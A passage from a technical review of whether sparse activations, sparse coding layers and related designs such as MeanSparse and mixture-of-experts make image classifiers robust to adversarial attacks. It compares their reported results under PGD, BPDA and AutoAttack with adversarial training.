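An attacker who wants to strengthen unit 1 therefore starts by adding atom 1 and removing part of atom 2. Once unit 2 is inactive, the attacker adds only atom 1. Paiton and colleagues say that, in general, the attack moves towards the unit's weight vector and then along it. The attacked image then looks more like the pattern that the unit detects. The researchers tested 100 units, each in 600 two-dimensional slices of image space, and found outward curvature in nearly all the slices that matter for natural images.

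This argument concerns the direction of the attack, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't directly predict the size of the change needed. They also point out that several ReLU layers in a row can produce curved surfaces, though ordinary training doesn't guarantee this.

The experiment measured how much the attack had to change an image to fool each network. It compared networks with an LCA first layer, which had learned its atoms without labels, with fully connected networks that used a relative of ReLU. The two kinds had the same number of trainable weights and similar clean accuracy on MNIST and on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The attack picked a wrong class at random and followed the gradient until the network was 90% confident in that class. To make this threshold fair, the researchers also matched how well each network's confidence reflected its accuracy.

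In all but one comparison of two-layer networks, fooling the LCA version took a larger average change to the image. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10 and with a deeper classifier after the LCA layer. On MNIST, people could usually recognise the target digit more easily in the images that fooled the LCA network, as the theory predicts, but on CIFAR-10 the changes had no clear meaning.

The attack had no limit on how much it could change an image, so these results are distances and can't be converted into a robust accuracy. The attack also didn't look for the smallest change, and a better attack might have closed the gap. The study didn't include an adversarially trained network for comparison.

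### Attacks with full knowledge of the layer

*LCANets* (2022) moved the LCA layer to the front of standard convolutional networks. Its abstract claims the first attacks on such a network with full knowledge of its sparse coding layer. In the slides for the conference talk, also titled *LCANets*, Teti groups the work of Paiton and colleagues with earlier studies whose attackers knew little or nothing about the sparse coding layer. That description fits defences that clean an image before an ordinary network classifies it, but it fits the Paiton study less well. The study's published attack formula takes the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the image, and the path from image to loss runs through the LCA layer.

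The new networks were ResNets, tested on CIFAR-10 and on UCF-101, a collection of video clips of human actions. Their clean accuracy was competitive with that of standard networks, and they performed significantly better on corrupted images. On UCF-101, Teti describes the LCA version of ResNet50 as competitive under a black-box attack, in a comparison that included an adversarially trained ResNet50, but not robust under PGD with full access to the network. *LCANets* concludes that sparse coding layers are "not very robust to white-box attacks", contrary to earlier hypotheses. The layer did make networks more robust when they were also adversarially trained.

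*LCANets++* (2023) reports results for sound recordings instead of images. It compares a plain convolutional network, one with a single LCA layer and one with several under two attacks, PGD and a single gradient-sign step.

| Network | Attack | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.016 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | PGD | 86.6% | 38.2% | 14.7% | 7.3% | 2.5% |
| One LCA layer | PGD | 93.9% | 2.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
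| Several LCA layers | PGD | 95.0% | 58.8% | 58.5% | 57.9% | 56.7% |
| Several LCA layers | Single step | 95.0% | 67.9% | 41.8% | 41.7% | 41.4% |

The network with one LCA layer was far more fragile under PGD than the plain network, possibly because its atoms overlap. When two units with an overlap of 0.6 are both active, a sparse coding layer can magnify a change to its input by a factor of up to 1.58, compared with 1.26 for a ReLU layer. At an overlap of 0.95, these limits rise to 4.5 and 1.4. Large dictionaries contain many similar atoms, and an attacker who knows the layer can target the pairs that magnify changes the most.

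The network with several LCA layers looks much stronger, but its results show two of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues associate with masked gradients. Tripling the budget barely lowers accuracy under PGD, and at budgets of 0.016 and above, a single-step attack lowers accuracy more than PGD does. The long chains of iterations in several layers may have made the gradient unreliable. If so, the true robust accuracy at a budget of 0.03 could be far below 41.4%.

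### Raising the penalty when an image looks disturbed

*Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2022) also used sparse coding deeper inside the network, replacing some or all of the convolutions with layers that solve the sparse coding problem using an iterative method called FISTA. Backpropagation works through these iterations, so the whole network trains on labelled images in the usual way. The resulting networks matched standard ones on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and beat them on CIFAR-100, a better result than earlier sparse coding networks had achieved at practical speeds. More recently, *WARP-LCA* (Kasenbacher, Ehret and colleagues, 2025) presented a more efficient convolutional version of LCA.

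The defence is to raise λ after training. Dai and colleagues cite a theorem showing that, if the clean input's code is sparse enough and λ is proportional to the length of the disturbance, no atom outside the original support becomes active and the code changes at most in proportion to the disturbance. In the two-atom example, raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 keeps unit 2 inactive even under the sideways change of 0.2, but it also weakens the signal, reducing unit 1's output from 0.8 to 0.5.

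The defender doesn't know how large the disturbance is, so the method estimates it from the residual, the part of the input that the code fails to reconstruct. The researchers add different amounts of random noise to the training images, find the best λ for each amount, and fit a line relating λ to the average residual. They then measure the average residual on the test images and use the line to choose λ.

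This procedure suits random noise, most of which doesn't resemble any active atom and so ends up in the residual. But an attacker can alter the image without affecting the residual. For example, the change of 0.05 along atom 1 raises unit 1's output by 0.05 and leaves the residual unchanged. The procedure also averages over the test set, so one attacked image among thousands of clean ones would hardly affect the average, and λ would stay low.

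Dai and colleagues report that their networks can be much more robust to adversarial perturbations than classical networks, which are a weaker baseline than adversarially trained networks at the same budget. A strict test would backpropagate through every FISTA step and let the attacker anticipate how the defender will set λ.

### A front end that discards almost everything

Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2020), in *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations*, compared their design directly with adversarial training and worked hard to break it. For CIFAR-10, they used sparse coding to learn 500 atoms for patches of 4 by 4 pixels, which contain only 48 colour values. Having many more atoms than values makes the dictionary overcomplete. At run time, however, the front end doesn't solve the sparse coding problem. It processes each patch in a few quick steps:

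1. It computes how well each of the 500 atoms matches the patch and keeps the 50 strongest matches, positive or negative.
2. It drops each of those with a probability of 95%, so that on average at most 2.5 remain.
3. It sets a match to zero if its size is less than 3ε‖d‖₁, where d is the atom. Otherwise it keeps only the sign and multiplies it by ‖d‖₁.

An L∞ attack with budget ε can change the match with an atom d by at most ε‖d‖₁, which is 0.22 for an atom with 48 equal weights and a budget of 8/255. The attacker can therefore push a match of 0.8 below the threshold of 0.65, or raise one of 0.5 above it, but can't turn a positive output into a negative one. Random dropping makes either change less likely to matter, because any particular match is rarely kept.

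A small convolutional decoder turns the surviving values into an array the size of the original image, and a 32-layer ResNet classifies it. The decoder and classifier train together on clean images. At test time, the system averages its outputs over ten random runs.

The direct attack was a 20-step version of PGD that averaged the gradient over 40 random runs at each step. It backpropagated through the whole encoder, which has no iterative part, and used a smooth approximation for the final threshold. It left 61.28% accuracy at 8/255, which would have been far better than adversarial training. The researchers then built a substitute for their own network by keeping the encoder and training a new decoder to reconstruct the original image. Because the decoder's output resembled the encoder's input, they could compute the gradient as if the two together left the image unchanged. Images made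 this way cut the real network's accuracy to 39.53%.

| Front end | Clean accuracy | Direct attack | Attack through a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80.06% | 61.28% | 39.53% |
| Without the threshold and signs | 81.68% | 38.48% | 37.95% |
| Without random dropping | 76.93% | 76.61% | 34.68% |
| Without keeping only the top 50 | 65.72% | 23.35% | 29.95% |

The direct attack evidently had misleading gradients, because images made for an adversarially trained classifier, without any knowledge of the front end, did more damage, leaving 57.76% accuracy. In the table, the threshold seems to add 23 percentage points under the direct attack, but it adds less than two under the stronger of the two attacks in each row. Removing the random dropping makes the direct attack almost useless, even though it weakens the network.

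Keeping only the top 50 matches has the largest effect. Without that step, the lowest accuracy falls from 39.53% to 23.35%. This is some of the better evidence that sparse activations can contribute to robustness. However, the step also raises clean accuracy by 14 points, so part of the gain may come from a better classifier.

Adversarial training did slightly better on the same type of classifier. Ordinary adversarial training gave 79.41% clean and 42.05% robust accuracy, and a variant called TRADES gave 75.17% and 45.79%. The front end's 39.53% is also less certain, because the attack that produced it was discovered late and a further substitute might lower it again. The design is ineligible for RobustBench because its outputs are random.

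On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger photographs, the order was reversed. At 8/255, the front end kept 65.45% accuracy, TRADES 59.46% and ordinary adversarial training 53.32%, all with clean accuracy of about 80%. Bakiskan and colleagues suggest that the small training set of 9,469 images may have limited adversarial training. The result is encouraging, but it holds only if the substitute attack is close to the strongest possible. On CIFAR-10, the direct attack had overestimated accuracy by more than 20 points.

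### Training for a few strong activations

Three members of the same group later removed the separate encoder and tried to produce a similar kind of sparsity inside an ordinary network. Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow (2022), in *Neuro-Inspired Deep Neural Networks with Sparse, Strong Activations*, changed the first six blocks of VGG-16, a classic convolutional network. Their training rule is called Hebbian/anti-Hebbian, after the idea that connections between neurons that fire together grow stronger. At every image position, it rewards

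(average of the K largest activations) − λ · (average of the rest)

K is 10% of the units and λ is 0.1. For the six-unit layer used earlier to compare sparsity tools, with K = 2, the two averages are 1.85 and 0.275, so the reward is about 1.82. Training maximises this reward together with the usual classification objective. Enlarging all the weights could raise the reward artificially, so the layer divides each unit's total by the length of its weight vector.

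The second change is divisive normalisation, in which strong activations suppress weak ones. The layer divides every activation at a position by

0.1 × M_max + 0.9 × M

where M is the average activation at that position and M_max is the highest such average anywhere in the image. In the six-unit layer, M is 0.8. If that is also the highest average, the strongest activation becomes 2.5/0.8, or about 3.1. At a position where all the activations are 100 times weaker, dividing by the local average alone would also give 3.1, so faint noise would look like a strong signal. With M_max included, the result is only 0.29.

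Finally, a threshold set separately for each unit and image keeps about the top 20% of the unit's responses and sets the rest to zero. The whole process takes one pass, with no iterative solver, so an attacker can send gradients through all of it. The defence was tested on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack and other gradient-based attacks.

| Network | Clean accuracy | With Gaussian noise | L∞ attack, 2/255 | L2 attack, 0.25 |
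|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VGG-16 | 92.5% | 26.6% | 10.4% | 13.9% |
| All three changes | 87.3% | 64.0% | 21.5% | 27.6% |
| Without Hebbian/anti-Hebbian training | 89.7% | 50.4% | 8.8% | 11.7% |
| Without divisive normalisation | 90.4% | 46.7% | 12.3% | 17.4% |
| Without thresholds | 89.9% | 37.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% |

Robust accuracy doubles, but at an L∞ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual size. A test at 8/255 would hide a benefit this modest. The study doesn't compare the network with adversarial training, but figures from Bakiskan and colleagues allow a rough comparison. Their adversarially trained networks kept between 42% and 46% accuracy at 8/255. Every change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so those networks would have at least that much robust accuracy at 2/255, which is about twice as much as the sparse network has.

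Every combination of the three changes in the table improves accuracy on noisy images, but without the special training or the thresholds, the network does worse under attack than standard VGG-16. This supports the argument in the 2021 exchange that filtering noise is different from stopping an attack.

Cekic and colleagues found that gradient-free attacks gave attackers no additional benefit, and concluded that gradient masking doesn't explain the gain. That is reasonable evidence, but the thresholds should also be tested with the averaging attack that defeated k-winners-take-all (k-WTA). Keeping the top 20% of a unit's responses across an image amounts to k-WTA within one feature map, and it causes similar jumps when two positions swap ranks.

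### Competition and sparsity in work from 2026

In *ConwayNet* (2026), networks with lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring units suppress each other, classified MNIST digits with a bright square pasted at a random place. A square of 10 by 10 pixels turned 17.0% of their correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 21.3% for a plain convolutional network. Because the square was placed at random, not optimised to cause errors, this test is closer to noise than to an attack. Resistance to noise improved most in shallow networks where the inhibition acted directly on the image, and less in a deeper network where it acted only on learned features.

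In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) tested language models. They inserted a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a layer's activations from a few learned features, into Gemma-2 9B, then transferred attacks optimised against the unmodified model. These attacks succeeded on 0.9% of prompts with about 11 active features and on 21.2% with about 310. The researchers varied the sparsity only in these transfer tests, which are a weaker test of robustness because a failed attack may only mean that the two models differ.

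## Does sparsity add anything to adversarial training?

None of the sparse designs so far has clearly beaten adversarial training on CIFAR-10 against attacks adapted to the design. But a defender could combine the two by adding sparsity to an adversarially trained network. Earlier attempts to do this had conflicting results. k-WTA seems to have destroyed adversarial training's protection, while *LCANets* reported that a sparse coding layer increased it. The most prominent attempt is MeanSparse, a 2024 method that appeared to raise the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.6 percentage points, but that gain disappears when the attacker accounts for the way MeanSparse blocks gradients.

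### A threshold around the mean

MeanSparse works on the channels of a convolutional network, each of which holds one unit's responses at every position in the image. The MeanSparse paper argues that small variations around a channel's average contribute little to clean accuracy but carry much of an attacker's disturbance, so the method removes them and keeps the large ones.

The rule follows from a sparsity penalty that counts activations instead of adding up their sizes, known as an L0 penalty. If μ is the channel's average activation over the training images, the penalised loss is

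L(f(x), y) + γ · (the number of activations that differ from μ)

A count changes in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient. The usual way round this is to apply the count to a copy z of the activations a, and to penalise any distance between the two. For given activations, the best copy minimises

½ Σᵢ (zᵢ − aᵢ)² + γ · (the number of zᵢ that differ from μ)

Each activation has only two sensible options. Setting zᵢ to μ costs ½(aᵢ − μ)², while leaving it at aᵢ costs γ. The mean is cheaper whenever aᵢ lies within √(2γ) of it. MeanSparse expresses this cut-off as a multiple α of the channel's standard deviation σ, which gives the final rule:

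z = μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and z = a otherwise

This is hard thresholding around the mean, μ, instead of around zero, so the deviations from μ become sparse. The output itself isn't sparse in the ordinary sense, because the blocked activations are usually not zero. But μ is the same for every image, so it acts on the next layer much like a constant.

Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and α is 0.25. The operator then replaces every activation between 0.4 and 0.6 with 0.5. The table shows what happens when an attack raises five activations by 0.03 each.

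| Activation | Output | Activation under attack | Output under attack | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.03 |
| −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.17 | −0.17 | 0.03 |

The operator removes the disturbance from the activation of 0.45, but it magnifies the one at 0.58, which crosses the edge of the band.

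MeanSparse modifies a network after training. One pass through the training images is enough to measure μ and σ for every channel, so adding the operator takes little compute even if training the network took a lot. If the operator were applied during training, μ and σ would keep changing with the weights, blocked activations would pass no gradient back, and the jumps at the edges of the band could weaken the PGD search that adversarial training depends on.

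α determines how much the operator blocks. If the activations follow a bell curve, an α of 0.1 blocks 8% of them, 0.25 blocks 20% and 1 blocks 68%. A defender could raise α until clean accuracy begins to fall. Choosing the α with the highest robust accuracy is riskier, because if the operator merely makes adversarial images harder for the attack to find, measured robust accuracy will be highest at the α that makes them hardest to find.

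### Does the flat region hide the gradient?

Inside the band, the operator's slope is zero, so a gradient-based attack sees no benefit in moving those activations. Whether the operator also removes the disturbance depends on the jumps. Suppose an attacker shifts every activation in a channel by a small amount. Activations outside the band pass the shift on in full. Most of those inside pass on nothing, but the few that cross an edge jump by ασ. For a bell curve, the average share of the shift that gets through is

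1 − P(|Z| ≤ α) + 2αφ(α)

Here P(|Z| ≤ α) is the share of activations inside the band, and φ(α) is the height of the standard bell curve at the band's edge. With α at 0.25, the sum is 1 − 0.197 + 0.193 = 0.996, so the jumps restore nearly everything the flat region removes. A soft threshold around the mean has no jumps and would pass on only 80%, but it would also shrink every large deviation, including the useful ones.

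The gradient leaves out the jumps and is zero for a fifth of the activations, although on average the channel behaves almost as if the operator weren't there. This error can build up with depth. If ten layers each closed a fifth of their activations at random, a path through all ten would stay open only 11% of the time. Real activations don't follow an exact bell curve, and a deep network doesn't simply average them, but the calculation suggests that hard thresholding around the mean hides a disturbance from the attacker more than it filters it out.

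An attacker can target MeanSparse's operator by running the image through the real network but computing the gradient as if the operator passed every activation through unchanged. This technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), suits MeanSparse because passing activations through unchanged is close to the operator's average behaviour.

RobustBench lists the results of such an attack for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In both cases the attacker used BPDA with AutoAttack's self-tuning version of PGD. The figures date from April 2026.

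| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | With MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | With MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse hardly changes clean accuracy, as the MeanSparse paper claimed. It raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100, but BPDA lowers accuracy by more than those gains on both datasets. Each modified network now ranks second on its leaderboard, directly behind the same network without MeanSparse.

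The comparison is fair to MeanSparse because BPDA has nothing to replace in the original networks, so on them it reduces to an attack that AutoAttack already contains. The remaining deficits of 0.6 and 0.4 points are small and don't establish that the operator does harm, but there is no sign of a benefit either. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free method that should catch some cases of gradient masking, yet of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, BPDA broke 218 that AutoAttack had missed.

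The inventors also reported gains in accuracy under AutoAttack of 2.6 points on ImageNet (from 59.56% to 62.12%) and 2.3 points on CIFAR-10 under an L2 budget (from 84.97% to 87.28%). An earlier version of the ImageNet result was only 59.64%. BPDA removed 2.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 on CIFAR-100 under the L∞ budget, so a similar loss would cancel most or all of the ImageNet and L2 gains.

### Choosing among experts

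A network can also be sparse in larger pieces. A mixture-of-experts layer contains several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small gate that scores them for each image. The network runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores:

output = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · eᵢ(x), with gᵢ = 0 for every expert that the gate doesn't select

If four experts score 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and k is 2, only the first two run. All the units in the other two are inactive for that image, though they may be active for another.

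One argument for sparse mixture-of-experts layers is that they can have a smaller Lipschitz constant than dense ones, because each expert handles only part of the range of possible images. In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on CIFAR-100 by using these layers in place of blocks or single convolutions in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They trained some networks normally and others on images attacked with seven-step PGD, then tested all of them against 20-step PGD and its self-tuning version.

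After ordinary training, the expert layers brought little or no improvement. After adversarial training, networks with expert layers were significantly more robust than the plain ResNets, and their clean accuracy was equal or slightly higher. The most reliable design replaced only one block, in the last stage of the network. Robustness rose with the number of experts up to about eight, then declined.

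It isn't clear that sparsity produced the improvement. Running two experts instead of one consistently raised robust accuracy, but it should have lowered it if inactive units were the source of the protection. Running more than two brought smaller gains. Extra experts also give the network more weights to train, so capacity could explain part of the improvement.

Gates tend to send most images to a few experts, and the others then stop learning, much as dead units do under top-k. Pavlitska and colleagues tried two training terms meant to spread the images evenly. Entropy loss worked reasonably well, but with switch loss almost all the images went to a single expert.

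The researchers then turned off the gate and sent every image through one fixed expert. In some networks trained with switch loss, several experts each did better alone than the complete network. Their accuracy under PGD reached roughly 25%, up to 7.5 points above the adversarially trained ResNet-18. Each expert has the same structure as the block it replaced, so a network with one fixed expert is an ordinary ResNet-18, with the same units available for every image. Its advantage must come from its training, not from selecting experts while it runs. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that concentrating the attacked images on a few experts trained those experts more thoroughly.

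The tests also leave the gate largely unexamined. An attacker who makes two experts swap ranks causes a sudden change in the output, as with k-WTA, but neither version of PGD deliberately searches for such swaps. Pavlitska and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues, who treated the gate as a weak point and trained it jointly with the experts to resist attacks. Zhang and colleagues also found that, under adversarial training alone, networks with expert layers behaved much like dense ones despite their larger capacity.

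### Does adversarial training make a network sparse?

If adversarial training already produces the useful kind of sparsity, there may be little left for an added operator to do. The earlier result for linear classifiers suggests that it might. A deep network is nearly linear over a small enough range, so its worst loss within a small L∞ budget is approximately

L(f(x), y) + ε · Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

Adversarial training with a small L∞ budget resembles ordinary training with an L1 penalty on the gradient with respect to the image, not on the activations. Suppose two networks have gradients of (3, 4) and (5, 0) over two pixels. Both gradients have an L2 norm of 5, so an L2 attacker can do equal damage to either network. But their L1 norms are 7 and 5, so L∞ training favours the second network, which depends on only one pixel.

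*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* proves a version of this for two-class networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The result applies in the limit where the amount of data and the number of units grow while the attack budget and the usual penalty on large weights shrink together. In that limit, training selects, from the most accurate classifiers possible, one that minimises a combination of the gradient's average L1 size and a measure of the network's complexity. The gradient should then be close to zero for most images and involve few pixels for images near the boundary between the classes.

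The theorem explains a tendency but doesn't predict what a real network will do. It covers a method similar to adversarial training, and the two are identical only for certain loss functions. It also requires (log n)^1.5 / (ε√n) to approach zero, where n is the number of training images. If ε shrinks as n^(−1/3), which the theorem allows, this quantity is about 5.9 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and still 5.1 for a million images.

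The experiments are better evidence about deep networks. They compared normally trained and adversarially trained versions of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 on ImageNet. Even a small training budget reduced the L1 size of the gradient considerably, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. A larger share of the gradient's entries also fell below fixed thresholds, but this could be only because the whole gradient had shrunk.

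A further measure, Hoyer sparsity, avoids the problem because it ignores scale. For a gradient with n entries, it is

(√n − L1 size / length) / (√n − 1)

This measure of sparsity is 0 when all the entries are equal in size and 1 when only one is non-zero. It rose with the training budget in both networks. Neither training against L2 attacks nor a stronger penalty on the weights increased it. The effect therefore seems to come from the L∞ budget, as the two-pixel calculation suggests, and not from robustness in general.

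A sparse gradient doesn't imply sparse activations. In the fully connected layer from the first section, only one of the four units responds to the image (1, 1), but that unit's total, x₁ + x₂, depends on both pixels. In the pruned layer, all four units respond, but if the class score subtracts the third activation from the first, it equals (x₁ + 2) − (2 − x₁), or 2x₁. Its gradient is sparse because it depends on only one pixel. L∞ training encourages dependence on fewer inputs, which also reduced the worst-case shift of the linear classifier.

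Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measured something closer to activation sparsity, but in a language model. He gave two copies of GPT-2 Small the same further training, except that half of one copy's loss came from text with internal word representations perturbed by PGD. After training, PGD raised that copy's loss by 0.36 and the ordinary copy's by 1.64.

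Elimadi trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both copies, each using an average of 32 of 12,288 features per word fragment. At this sparsity, the reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust copy. Its error was also lower after normalisation, which matters because smaller activations can reduce the error by themselves. When the models had to choose which of two names completes a sentence, 1,196 features were active in the robust copy and 1,612 in the ordinary one.

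These results measure how well a sparse description fits the activations. The autoencoder imposes the sparsity, and the activations themselves can all be non-zero. Elimadi's third measure, which gave mixed results, was how many of the model's 32,491 internal connections were needed to reproduce its behaviour on the same task. To recover 95% of that behaviour, the robust copy needed 2,000 connections and the ordinary copy 16,000, but to recover 70%, the robust copy needed 1,000 and the ordinary copy 512.

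Neither paper reports the share of active units in an adversarially trained image network. This share would be easy to measure across several training budgets, and would show whether robust image networks also develop the kind of sparsity that defenders have tried to impose.

### Comparison with noise and a filter

If sparsity helps because it filters disturbances, it should do at least as well as a filter that takes little compute. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) tests such a filter, which doesn't make anything sparse. The method adds random noise to the image and then smooths it repeatedly with a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The bilateral filter gives more weight to pixels of similar colour, so it smooths flat areas but largely preserves edges. The noise has a standard deviation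 of about 46 levels out of 255, far more than the attacker's 8.

The researchers give a geometric reason for combining noise with a filter. Noise works well against an attack that succeeds only at a few isolated points, because it moves the image off them, but it fails when a large region around the attacked image is also misclassified. A filter pulls a disturbed image back towards the original, which works unless misclassified images lie very close to the original.

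They first tried the combination on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, using a small network called EfficientNet-B0. Under an attack of about 8/255 that averaged gradients over the noise, the plain network scored 0.2%. The filter alone raised this to 1.2%, the noise alone to 12.0% and both together to 18.9%. More filtering at test time brought the best version to 30.8%, below the 40.3% from a fast form of adversarial training. Smoothing by itself did very little here, although the reply in the 2021 exchange had claimed that a mild blur would do much better than sparsity.

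The combination helped more when added to adversarial training. The next table covers three WideResNets, which are ResNets with more channels per layer. The numbers in each name are the depth and width, in that order. The last column shows results under a version of AutoAttack that averages over the noise.

| Network | Without noise and filter, AutoAttack | With both, AutoAttack | With both, averaging AutoAttack |
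|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-4 | 58.28% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 64.40% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WideResNet-82-12 | 71.41% | 74.32% | 73.00% |

Standard AutoAttack overstates this gain too, but unlike with MeanSparse, part of it remains: 4.1 and 6.5 points for the smaller networks and 1.6 for the largest. The comparison for the largest network is loose because other researchers trained the plain version, using three times as many artificial images. That version's clean accuracy was 93.04%, compared with 90.12% for the version with noise and filtering. The best filtered network reaches 73.00%, slightly below the CIFAR-10 leader's 73.71%, but Stalder and colleagues used only about 35% as much computation to train it. The filter itself adds almost no computation. Ten passes take 3.6 million arithmetic operations per image, compared with 52 billion for the largest network.

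A stronger attack could still lower these figures. Stalder and colleagues suspect that the filter masks some gradients, because its advantage at large budgets mostly vanished under an attack they designed for it. That attack leaves out the noise and computes its gradient from the filtered image. The filtered networks kept an advantage at the standard budget, but the attack runs for only ten steps and isn't especially strong. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it left an undefended network with 16.1% accuracy, whereas a standard attack left 10.9%.

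None of the study's seven attacks tested the filter with images made to fool the same network without it, which is the method that finally broke random pruning. The random noise makes the design ineligible for RobustBench, so its claimed rank of third overall comes from the researchers' own comparison with the published scores.

On the ImageNet subset, where the budget was 4/255 and the networks had no adversarial training, noise alone did about as well as noise followed by the filter. Under the averaging attack, noise alone scored 36.1%, noise followed by the filter scored 37.1%, the filter alone scored 28.1%, and the plain network scored 11.5%.

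## Can sparsity make a network easier to attack?

Most sparse designs have protected networks only slightly or not at all against well-designed attacks. Sparsity might also do harm by concentrating a network's sensitivity in a few directions that an attacker can exploit, making features interfere with each other, or removing capacity that a robust network needs.

### A few dominant rows

The argument about concentration comes from *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, which tested penalties, such as group lasso, that make a network rely on fewer units. A layer's weights form a matrix with one row for each unit. If a few rows hold most of the weight, the layer is easy to compress, because a designer can delete the other units with little effect on the layer's output. But the same concentration can raise the layer's operator norm, the largest factor by which the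 layer can magnify a change in its input.

For L∞ changes, this factor is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. For L2 changes, it is the largest singular value. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions.

The three matrices in the table are 4 × 4. The squared weights of each add up to 16, so all three have the same total energy. The square root of that sum, here 4, is the Frobenius norm, ‖W‖F.

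| Weights | Largest L∞ magnification | Largest L2 magnification |
|---|---|---|
| Even: every entry is 1 or −1, with rows at right angles | 4 | 2 |
| One row: a row of 2s and three rows of zeros | 8 | 4 |
| Diagonal: a single 2 in each row and column | 2 | 2 |

The one-row and diagonal matrices contain the same weights, four 2s and twelve zeros. The one-row matrix has twice the L∞ and L2 factors of the even matrix, while the diagonal matrix has half the even matrix's L∞ factor and the same L2 factor. The harm therefore comes from the arrangement of the zeros rather than their number.

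The paper's bound for a layer with h inputs and h units is

‖W‖∞ ≤ (1 − e)/(1 − β) · (√(hr) + hs)/k · ‖W‖F

Here k is the number of dominant rows, and e is the share of the total absolute weight in the other rows. The spread β is the relative drop from the largest dominant row to the smallest. Within each row, r entries dominate, and the remaining entries together have s times the row's length. For a given amount of energy, a layer can magnify an L∞ attack more if fewer rows dominate, if those rows hold more of the weight, or if they are unequal in size. It can magnify the attack less if each row relies on fewer inputs. A similar bound for L2 attacks replaces the row sizes with singular values.

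For the matrices in the table, e, β and s are all zero, and the bound gives 4, 16 and 2. It is exact for the even and diagonal matrices but twice the true value for the one-row matrix. In general, if k equal rows hold all the weight, the bound is proportional to 1/k, while the true magnification is proportional to 1/√k. Going from 100 dominant rows to 25 therefore quadruples the bound but doubles the true magnification.

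A higher operator norm doesn't always help the attacker. The next layer may not respond to the direction this one magnifies, or the signal may grow as much as the attack does. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the even matrix gives one unit a total of 4, which an L∞ attack can change by 4ε. The one-row matrix gives a total of 8, which the attack can change by 8ε, so the relative change is ε in both cases.

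An experiment on MNIST suggests that, in practice, the signal grows less than the effect of the attack. The researchers trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 units and penalised the sum of the layer's singular values, so that a few dominated. They held the Frobenius norm fixed, which rules out a change in overall scale as the cause. Stronger penalties sharply reduced robust accuracy. The attacks also aligned more closely with the dominant directions and caused a larger change in the hidden layer's output, relative to the size of that output.

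### Tests on larger networks

For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the researchers used a version of group lasso that depends only on how unevenly weight is distributed across rows, not on the overall size of the weights. They attacked the networks with AutoPGD, the self-tuning version of PGD in AutoAttack, at a quarter of the usual budget (2/255 for L∞). As the penalty grew, robust accuracy fell both in absolute terms and as a share of clean accuracy, so the drop wasn't simply because the penalised networks were worse classifiers. VGG16 on CIFAR-100 and a wide ResNet on photographs of house numbers showed the same pattern.

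Ordinary group lasso had a more mixed effect. At very low strengths it made ResNet18 slightly more robust, and the gain was larger than the variation between training runs. According to the paper, the penalty shrinks the weights, which improves robustness, but also concentrates them, which reduces it. At higher strengths, the harm from concentration outweighs the benefit of shrinkage.

Adversarial training didn't remove the difference. The researchers took a network trained with a strong penalty and one trained without it, and trained both for ten more passes through the data. They varied the share of attacked images to trade clean accuracy for robustness, but the penalised network always had the worse trade-off. When they used adversarial training from the start, with the full budget of 8/255, all the networks became more robust and the relative effect of the penalty stayed the same.

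The weakness also carried over to a new task. After training ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the researchers fitted a new linear classifier to its features for CIFAR-10. The more concentrated the original network's weights were, the less robust the new classifier was, even though the researchers did not use the penalty in the second task.

A related test looked at universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on many images. Concentrating the weights made fully connected networks vulnerable to them. Enlarging all the weights made the networks easier to attack one image at a time but didn't produce universal perturbations. This fits the explanation, since a few sensitive directions in the weights are the same for every image.

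These results are fairly reliable evidence about structured sparsity, since the attack was reasonably strong and the networks contained no random steps or sudden thresholds that would disrupt its gradients. The results are much less direct evidence about sparse activations, because group lasso removes the same units for every image.

### Does concentration affect sparse activations?

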